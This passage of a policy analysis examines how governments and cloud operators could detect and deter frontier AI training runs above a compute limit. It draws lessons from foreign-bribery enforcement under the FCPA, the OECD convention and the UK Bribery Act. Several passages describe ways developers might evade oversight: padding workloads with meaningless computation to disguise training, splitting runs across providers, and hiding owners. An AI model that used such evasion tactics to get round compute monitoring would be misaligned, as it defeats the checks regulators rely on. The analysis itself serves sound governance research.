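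A regulator could repeat the experiment on cloud companies. Its staff could pose as a shell company, ask for several thousand chips and record which providers asked who was behind it. This would reveal careless providers before a real developer found them.

### What the customer is computing

Once a workload is running, the cloud provider has evidence about it that does not depend on what the customer says. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers can probably tell what type of workload a large one is and how much computing it has used, mostly from information they already collect.

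| What the operator can observe | What it suggests | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved and hours billed | The most operations the customer could have performed | How busy the chips were, and in which number format |
| Network layout and traffic between servers | Whether thousands of chips are working on one job | What the traffic contains |
| Electricity use over time | Whether the chips speed up and pause together | Which model they are training |
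| Data entering and leaving the site | Whether the customer could have moved a large dataset or a model | What is in an encrypted file |

The bill alone gives a wide range. The invented rental comes to 32.4 million chip-hours. If every chip ran at full speed in a 16-bit format, the total would be:

- 32.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 operations

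Assuming the chips do useful work 40% of the time, the total is only 1.05 × 10^26 operations. The bill would therefore show only that the developer could have broken a limit of 10^26 operations.

Chip-hours are more useful for ruling out small customers. A customer that rented fewer than about 12.3 million B200 hours could not have reached 10^26 operations in a 16-bit format, even with the chips running at full speed. In an 8-bit format, the threshold is about 6.2 million hours, or 17 days on 15,000 chips. An operator could ignore every single-site customer below the 8-bit threshold, unless the customer was also renting elsewhere or using an even shorter format. For larger customers, the operator would need to measure how busy the chips were. When a customer rents whole machines and controls their software, the operator may have to measure this from outside, through the power supply and the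 network.

Large training runs use power in a recognisable pattern. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a run on up to 16,000 H100 chips, about as many as in the invented case. When all the chips waited for one another or saved their progress, the data centre's power use could suddenly change by tens of megawatts. Inference usually has a different pattern, because demand follows users' requests and separate groups of servers can answer them independently.

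Training has become harder to distinguish from inference as training methods have changed. Developers now often have a model attempt many problems and then adjust it to favour the successful attempts. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, so a training run can look partly like an ordinary chatbot service. A developer could also try to mislead the operator by adding meaningless work to smooth out the pattern of computing activity. Heim and colleagues list resistance to such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

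Even an accurate method would produce false alarms. Suppose operators monitor 1,000 large rentals, of which 10 are forbidden training runs. A method that recognises 95% of forbidden runs and wrongly flags 2% of the others would produce an average of 9.5 correct alarms and 19.8 false ones. About two thirds of the alarms would be false, so an operator should ask the customer for an explanation before shutting anything down.

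A cloud provider cannot determine some facts without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues give two examples: what kind of data the developer trained on, and whether it ran a particular safety test. A limit on the number of operations is therefore easier to check through a cloud provider than, say, a ban on training with data about dangerous viruses.

Yonadav Shavit proposes a stronger method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and an inspector could repeat short pieces of it to check whether the resulting weights matched the fingerprints. This could confirm how the developer trained the model, but inspectors would need to know where the chips were and trust the software inside them.

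### Customers' privacy and trade secrets

Noah Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, although they have the technical ability to do so. AI developers have a particular reason to want this promise kept, because they may be renting chips from a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out chips and develop AI models.

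Egan and Heim reply that a provider can do much of the checking without opening the customer's files, because the order specifies the type of chips, how to connect them and how long the customer needs them. They would still have providers collect the owners' home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers, and these records would be a valuable target for thieves. They also want providers to share information to catch customers who use several names, and ask the US government to explain how providers could do this without breaking antitrust law.

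European privacy law complicates an American duty of this kind. It allows companies to process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one imposed by the law of the EU or a member state. An operator in Germany that collects owners' details to satisfy BIS would need another justification, such as a legitimate business interest. An EU law requiring the same checks would largely solve this problem.

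Confidential computing could make the conflict worse or better. It encrypts data while the chips are working on it, so even the operator cannot read it. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, customers could use the same technology to prove specific facts about a training run without revealing the model or the data. A developer could then show, for example, that the run had stayed below 10^26 operations.

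Foreign customers may worry more about governments than about cloud companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the United States collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Noah Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent computers in other countries. This power also gives some American officials a reason to keep Chinese customers on American clouds, where intelligence agencies may be able to watch their progress.

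### Split runs and privately owned data centres

Egan and Heim propose that providers compare information about large customers to catch a developer that splits a training run among several providers, much as banks look for people who split their deposits. Operators may also notice the traffic between the sites. But developers can use training methods that exchange data less often, and an operator may not know that the server at the other end is part of the same run.

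Hidden owners are harder to deal with, because providers that compare customer lists will see only unrelated names. Providers could look for other links between customers, such as shared bank accounts, engineers or internet addresses, but these are more likely to expose a careless developer than one with skilled lawyers and accountants.

Customer checks do not apply if the developer owns the data centre. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Egan and Heim suggest defining "compute provider" broadly enough to include companies that supply themselves. Such a company would be reporting on itself, so a government would want inspectors or electricity records to check its reports.

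### What the home state would learn about a run in C

No existing arrangement guarantees that A would hear about the run. Several people would know part of the story:

| Source | What it could tell A | Why A might not hear |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything about the run | It is the company that A suspects |
| The company register in B | The subsidiary's directors and perhaps its owners | B may not collect or share owners' names |
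| The operator | The customer's name, the chip-hours and probably the type of workload | It answers to C and D and wants to keep the customer |
| C's government | The site's electricity use and chip imports | It may have no figures for individual tenants |
| A bank | A payment of about $130 million | The payment does not show what the chips did |
| The American government | Where exporters sent the chips, and any licence application | It may not share this, and the tenant may have changed |

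Banks are an underrated source of information because they already have to identify their customers. Egan and Heim point out that a company will usually have given its bank the ownership information that a cloud provider would need. Financial intelligence agencies from 166 jurisdictions also exchange information through the Egmont Group. But banks look for signs of crime, and a large payment from a technology company to a data centre is ordinary.

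The operator is the outsider best placed to detect a training run, because it knows the number of chips and the dates from the time it signs the contract. If D ran a scheme like Egan and Heim's, the operator could alert D's government before the run began. A would learn of the run in time only if D passed the alert on, since a formal request for legal assistance would probably take longer than the run.

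A treaty could require operators to notify the governments of C, D and the customer's home state of every large rental. The notice would need only the customer's name and ultimate parent, the number and type of chips, the dates and the maximum possible number of operations. A could compare it with its own list of licensed runs and question the developer's directors the same week. But if the operator had identified only the subsidiary and not its parent, the notice would go to B, and A would not learn of the rental unless B looked further.

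## What foreign-bribery law shows about enforcement abroad

Governments have tried to police their companies' bribery of foreign officials for longer than any other corporate conduct abroad. Such bribery resembles the training run in C because it happens abroad, often through a subsidiary or a hired agent, the host government may tolerate it, and the home state gains when its company wins the business. Governments have had laws against it since 1977 and a treaty since 1997, and researchers have measured some of the results.

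### The American law and its limits

After the Watergate scandal, US investigators looking into illegal campaign contributions found that companies also kept secret funds for paying foreign officials. More than 400 companies admitted to questionable payments. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, the first law anywhere to ban foreign bribery.

The FCPA covers American citizens and companies, and foreign companies whose shares trade on American exchanges. Originally, prosecutors had to show some use of interstate or foreign commerce, such as a phone call or bank transfer through the United States. In 1998 Congress removed this condition for US nationals and companies organised under US law. An American who arranges a bribe entirely within Jakarta therefore breaks US law, and the export rules on US persons apply on the same basis. The amendment also extended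 the law to other foreigners, but only for what they do on American territory.

A subsidiary incorporated abroad is usually outside the ban on bribery unless it acts as an agent of a company the Act covers. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring listed companies to keep accurate books for the whole group. If a subsidiary records a bribe as a consultant's fee, its parent may have broken the accounting rules, a violation that can be easier to prove than the bribe.

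The case of Lawrence Hoskins tested how far the Act extends to foreigners. Hoskins, a British citizen, worked in France for the engineering group Alstom. US prosecutors accused him of helping to arrange bribes for a power plant contract in Indonesia that Alstom's American subsidiary was pursuing. He did not visit the United States during the scheme. In 2018 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that prosecutors could not use conspiracy law to charge a foreigner whom the Act itself did not cover. They could still convict him if he had acted as the American subsidiary's agent. A jury found that he had, but the trial judge overturned that verdict for lack of evidence that the subsidiary controlled him. In 2022 the appeals court agreed with the judge but upheld Hoskins's convictions for money laundering.

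If A copied the FCPA, its law would not cover a foreign engineer who worked on the training run in C unless prosecutors could show that a company or citizen of A controlled the engineer's work. Proving control would be easy if the developer gave the orders directly and harder if the subsidiary in B did.

Courts rarely get to draw such limits, because most companies settle. Ross argues in *Using Foreign Relations Law to Limit Extraterritorial Application* that out-of-court settlements make prosecutors more likely to pursue foreigners whose conduct barely touched the United States. A foreign AI developer that depended on American customers and chips would also be under pressure to settle, even if it had a good legal defence.

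### The treaty that bound competitors

American prosecutors brought few FCPA cases in the law's first two decades. US companies complained that they were losing contracts to foreign rivals because of the law, and some governments openly helped those rivals. Germany, for example, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income until 1999. In 1988 Congress told the president to seek an agreement with the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. OECD members signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997, and it came into force in February 1999.

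Brewster (2020) argues that the treaty made the later growth in American enforcement possible because it established the ban as a shared legal principle. US prosecutors could then pursue American companies and their foreign competitors without seeming to impose a purely American rule. When Brewster wrote, foreign companies had paid seven of the ten largest FCPA penalties. Arnold & Porter's *The Extraterritorial Reach of the FCPA* (2012) reports that in 2011 foreign companies paid 72% of the penalties, though they made up 41% of the companies investigated.

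The treaty goes further than the arms agreements by requiring each member, under Article 2, to make companies liable for foreign bribery. A member whose legal system does not recognise crimes by companies may use civil or administrative penalties instead.

Article 4 of the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery* requires a member to claim jurisdiction when any part of the bribery takes place on its territory. Under the official commentary, the link does not need to be extensive, so approval from headquarters might be enough. The duty concerning nationals abroad is weaker. A member that already prosecutes its nationals for crimes abroad must do so for bribery on the same principles, but other members only have to review whether their rules are effective. If several members have jurisdiction over the same bribe, any of them can ask for consultations on who should prosecute. A training treaty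 could use the same procedure for A and B, although the consultations would have to take days rather than months.

Under Article 5 of the OECD convention, investigators and prosecutors must not be influenced by "considerations of national economic interest", relations with another state or the identity of the suspect. In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia after Saudi representatives threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The authorities cited national security, which Article 5 does not mention, and the House of Lords upheld the decision in 2008. The US Justice Department still pursued BAE, which pleaded guilty in 2010 to misleading the US government and paid $400 million.

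A government that wanted its developer to finish a banned training run would probably cite national security too. Negotiators could add security to the list of forbidden reasons, but the states with leading AI companies might then refuse to sign.

### Peer review

Officials from other OECD members visit the country under review, question prosecutors and publish a report. The country cannot veto the findings, but the OECD cannot fine it for failing to enforce the treaty. The early rounds covered the wording of laws and how governments applied them. In Phase 3, which began in 2010, reviewers examined whether governments investigated and punished their own companies, sometimes case by case. Reviewers told Australia that only one of its 28 referrals had led to prosecutions.

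*Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky 2017) reports that members of the OECD's Working Group on Bribery opened 150 new investigations in the four years after Phase 3 began, up from 80 in the four years before. A few countries accounted for most of these investigations. Drago Kos, then the group's chair, admitted that a country with little interest in its image might not do much.

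According to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026), members had punished at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery through criminal proceedings by the end of 2024, and had imposed 201 civil or administrative sanctions. The criminal proceedings punished an average of about 12 companies a year, across countries that together account for more than two thirds of world exports. The number of individuals punished fell from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year between 2022 and 2024.

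Sixteen of the 46 members had never punished anyone for foreign bribery. The number that had never punished a company is probably higher, since some members may have punished only individuals.

These totals are a rough guide to enforcement effort. Hungary completed more than two dozen actions, but all from one investigation. Finland completed far fewer but concluded new cases in most years from 2009 to 2016. A country may also have no cases because its companies do little business in corrupt places. A count of states that had never punished an illegal training run would be even less informative, since most states have no company capable of one.

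### The British offence of failing to prevent bribery

Prosecutors often struggle to prove that a large company's directors knew about a bribe. Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win it business, whether or not the directors knew. The company has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. The offence covers British companies and any foreign company that does part of its business in Britain, wherever the bribe takes place.

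A warning in a staff handbook is unlikely to protect a company from conviction under Britain's Bribery Act for failing to prevent bribery. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 employees, even though it had reported the bribes itself and argued that such a small business needed only simple controls. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to France, Britain and the United States. The British part of the case concerned its failure to prevent bribery in Malaysia, Indonesia and other countries. Airbus was registered in the Netherlands and had its headquarters in France, but the Act applied because it did enough business in Britain.

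Sanseverino's *The Impact of Anticorruption Laws* finds that American companies subject to the British law reduced their business in highly corrupt countries, compared with American companies not subject to it. Both groups were already subject to the FCPA, so a second enforcer seems to have had some further effect. The result does not show that the companies paid fewer bribes in the countries where they stayed.

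A version for the invented case could read:

1. A company of A commits an offence if it, a subsidiary or anyone performing services for either carries out a training run above 10^26 operations, anywhere in the world, without a licence from A.
2. If somebody other than the company carried out the run, the company has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent such runs.
3. The company must record every rental large enough for 10^25 operations, including its subsidiaries' rentals, and give the records to A's regulator on request.
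4. A company that cannot produce the records for a run loses the defence for that run.

A's prosecutors would have to prove the size of the run in C and the link between the subsidiary and the developer, but not that any director knew about it. The developer would then have to show what it had done to prevent the run. It might point to a rule that headquarters approves every large rental, or to software that stops a job at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, which this run would reach on about day 82. If the developer had paid the $130 million rent and received the weights, it would have little chance of persuading a jury that its controls were adequate.

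The defence would be more useful to a developer that hired an independent contractor to train a smaller model, checked the contractor's work and was deceived. It would also answer the objection that a parent could keep a file of warnings and ignore them, because the parent would have to prove that its procedures were adequate in practice.

British sentencing guidelines usually base the fine on the gross profit from the corrupt contract, multiplied by up to four. By the earlier deterrence calculation, the authorities would have to catch at least a quarter of offenders for even the highest multiple to deter a company that keeps its model.

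### Whether one country's prosecutions spur others

If the United States prosecuted another country's AI developer, that country might start enforcing its own law, as appears to have happened with foreign bribery. *The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman, 2011) found that, between 1998 and 2008, countries whose companies or citizens had faced an American bribery case were about twenty times more likely to begin enforcing their own bribery laws. Kaczmarek and Newman suggested that American cases alerted companies to the risk, helped local prosecutors win resources and embarrassed governments.

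Elizabeth Acorn and Michael Allen repeated the test in *Transnational Legal Spillover* (2021), using OECD records on 29 countries up to 2018. They found that an American case multiplied the odds of a first domestic case by 4.5 rather than 20. Only 18 countries had a first case in these data, so the margin of error is wide, from about 1.4 to 15 times. American cases had no statistically clear effect on whether a country kept enforcing afterwards.

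Acorn and Allen also suspected that American and local prosecutors were both responding to a country's trade with corrupt places, which creates more bribery for both to find. When they accounted for each country's exports to such places, the effect on first cases shrank further and was no longer statistically significant. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect, because it is compatible with anything from halving the odds to multiplying them by about 4.5. But it provides little evidence that one determined government can create lasting enforcement elsewhere.

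### Whether companies bribed less

Surveys of bribery are unreliable because companies lie or refuse to answer, and a company that fears prosecution at home has more reason to do either. Jensen and Malesky worked around this with a list experiment in annual surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam. Half the companies, chosen at random, received a list of three ordinary ways to speed up business registration, such as hiring a law firm. The other half received the same list plus "paid informal charge". Each company reported only how many it had done, so nobody could tell whether a particular company had paid a bribe.

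The companies with the longer list reported an average of 1.882 activities, and the others 1.629. The difference of 0.253 implies that about 25% of companies had paid a bribe to register.

The researchers then compared companies that had entered Vietnam before Phase 3 began in 2010 with those that entered afterwards. In their preferred analysis, bribery by companies from treaty members fell by 19.3 percentage points relative to companies from non-members. Most of that difference came from a 14.4-point rise in bribery by non-members' companies, while bribery by members' companies fell by only about 5 points.

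Enforcement at home made a large difference. The table shows a similar analysis that divides members by whether they had investigated or punished any foreign bribery in the previous year. The last column combines the relative change with the rise among non-members.

| Company's home state | Change relative to non-members' companies | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the treaty | – | Up 14.4 points |
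| Member with no enforcement | Down 13.9 points, not statistically significant | Up 0.5 points |
| Member with some enforcement | Down 22.5 points | Down 8.1 points |

Jensen and Malesky conclude that fear of a bad reputation kept companies based in countries with weak enforcement from bribing more, but that only investigations and punishment made companies bribe less. The evidence covers one country and one kind of bribe. It would miss companies that paid through a law firm or consultant, and the researchers could not make the same before-and-after comparison for government contracts.

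How much the treaty reduced bribery also depends on why companies from non-member countries bribed more. If bribery was rising across Vietnam as its economy opened up, the treaty kept its members' companies from following the trend. If the treaty itself caused the rise, comparing members with non-members exaggerates its benefit.

### Whether the bribery moved to other companies

Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) modeled the second possibility mathematically and called it regulatory leakage. When companies under the treaty stop bribing, or leave a corrupt market, rivals from non-member countries have a better chance of winning business there, so a bribe becomes a better investment for them. According to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery*, the rise in bribery by non-members' companies in Vietnam was large enough to offset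 the fall among members' companies. Chapman and colleagues tested some of the model's other predictions on the Vietnamese data, but they had no worldwide data on bribes or on which companies competed.

Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) ran that test in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*. They collected more than a thousand alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019, counting only those that someone outside the briber's home country had uncovered, so that a country's companies wouldn't look more corrupt than others just because its own prosecutors were zealous. They also used trade figures to estimate how directly companies from different countries competed.

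Where companies under the stricter reviews faced little competition from companies outside them, their bribery fell by an amount roughly equal to its previous average. Where that competition was fiercest, the outside companies added nearly twice as many cases as the reviewed companies had cut. The second figure applies to extreme conditions, and detected cases are only a fraction of all bribery. Still, the treaty apparently reduced bribery by the companies it covered but increased total bribery in some markets.

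Leakage could be more direct with training than with bribery. If A stops its developer from renting the 15,000 chips in C, the operator can still rent them to a developer from outside the treaty, perhaps at a lower price. Chip exporters could prevent this by attaching the limit to the chips. A treaty that covered every country with a capable developer would also prevent it, and that coverage is more achievable for training than for bribery because so few countries have such developers. China and India still haven't joined the bribery convention, though Indonesia and Thailand, where Chinese companies have reportedly used advanced chips, asked to join in 2025.

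### The American pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening FCPA cases for 180 days, with individual exceptions, and to review those already open. Cahill's *Perspective on the Pause* (2025) explains that the attorney general also had to write new guidelines that fit the administration's economic and foreign policy aims. According to IBA Global Insight's *Trump’s ‘America First’ stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*, Trump told reporters that the law was "practically" a disaster because it made deals so hard.

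The order said that excessive enforcement harmed "American economic competitiveness and, therefore, national security" (quoted in Arnold & Porter's *President Trump Presses Pause on FCPA Enforcement*, 2025). That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Article 5. The administration could reply that it was also protecting national security, and that the convention leaves prosecutors free to set priorities. But under the official commentary, prosecutors should use that freedom for professional reasons, not political ones.

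The Justice Department ended the pause early, after about four months, by publishing guidelines in June 2025 that gave priority to cases involving drug cartels, national security or harm to American companies' ability to compete fairly. Nephew (2026), who coordinated American anti-corruption policy abroad under President Biden, reports in *A Year Later* that the department closed about half of its open cases. It resolved only three cases against companies in 2025, including two that the companies themselves had reported in earlier years. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the Act against listed companies, brought none. Anderson adds in *Making Sense of the Pause, Reset and Emergent Risk in FCPA Enforcement* that prosecutors ended some settlements and monitoring arrangements early.

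Cases against individuals have continued. In February 2026 prosecutors won a trial that the pause had delayed, and in August a jury convicted a former investment banker of conspiring to bribe officials in Ghana. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) describes two guilty pleas in October. One came from a former sales manager at the aircraft-maintenance firm BizJet, more than 14 years after the company settled its own case.

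Other countries have filled part of the gap. Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint task force of prosecutors, which Nephew says would normally have included the United States. In October 2026 Brazil settled with a Swiss banknote-equipment company for 69.2 million reais (about $13 million) over payments to win contracts with the Brazilian mint. The United States remains subject to peer review, although the Justice Department did not attend the OECD group's meeting in March 2025. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration’s Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025) expressed hope that peer review would restrain the administration by making it explain itself to other members.

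Nobody yet knows whether companies are paying more bribes as a result. Bribes often take years to come to light, and Nephew acknowledges that the evidence is incomplete. A cautious company also has reason to keep obeying the law, because prosecutors generally have at least five years to bring a bribery charge, so a future administration could still prosecute.

A similar pause in enforcement would do more damage to a training limit than to bribery law. The hypothetical developer could complete its training run during a four-month pause. Other countries would also find it harder to take over enforcement from the United States, because a country like France can prosecute a bribe under its own law but cannot stop Nvidia from shipping chips.

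### How far the comparison goes

| | Foreign bribery | A frontier training run |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A single payment can pass as a consultant's fee | Thousands of chips and tens of megawatts for months, though the operator may not know who the real customer is |
| Number of actors | Many thousands of exporters and their agents | A small number of developers and large data centres |
| Harm from one breach | Usually limited to a contract, a market or a government | Possibly worldwide and irreversible, if the fears behind the limit are right |
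| Gain to the home state | Export earnings and jobs | Possibly an economic and military lead |
| Time in which enforcement is useful | Years | Mainly the weeks before and during the run |

Frontier AI training is easier to police than bribery because it is more visible and few developers do it. The low number of bribery convictions is therefore a poor guide to how many forbidden training runs a government would catch if it tried.

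Foreign-bribery law is a better guide to how hard governments try to enforce such rules. Many members of the bribery convention have neglected to enforce it, even though they usually risk only a lost contract by doing so, and Britain dropped the BAE case when it stood to lose more. Governments would be even more tempted to neglect enforcement if it threatened their lead over a rival in AI. The evidence from Vietnam suggests that a state's companies would not cut back on what a treaty bans if the state signed it but didn't enforce it.

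Brewster's explanation for the growth of American enforcement is more encouraging. It suggests that the United States and China might each restrain their own developers under a shared rule if each could verify what the other's developers were doing.

Punishment after the offence is the part of bribery law that transfers least well to AI training. Prosecutors can charge a briber a decade later and still deter others, but a training limit needs licences and inspections before the run starts. Peer review would also have to be much faster than the OECD's, which took five years to complete one round of Phase 3.
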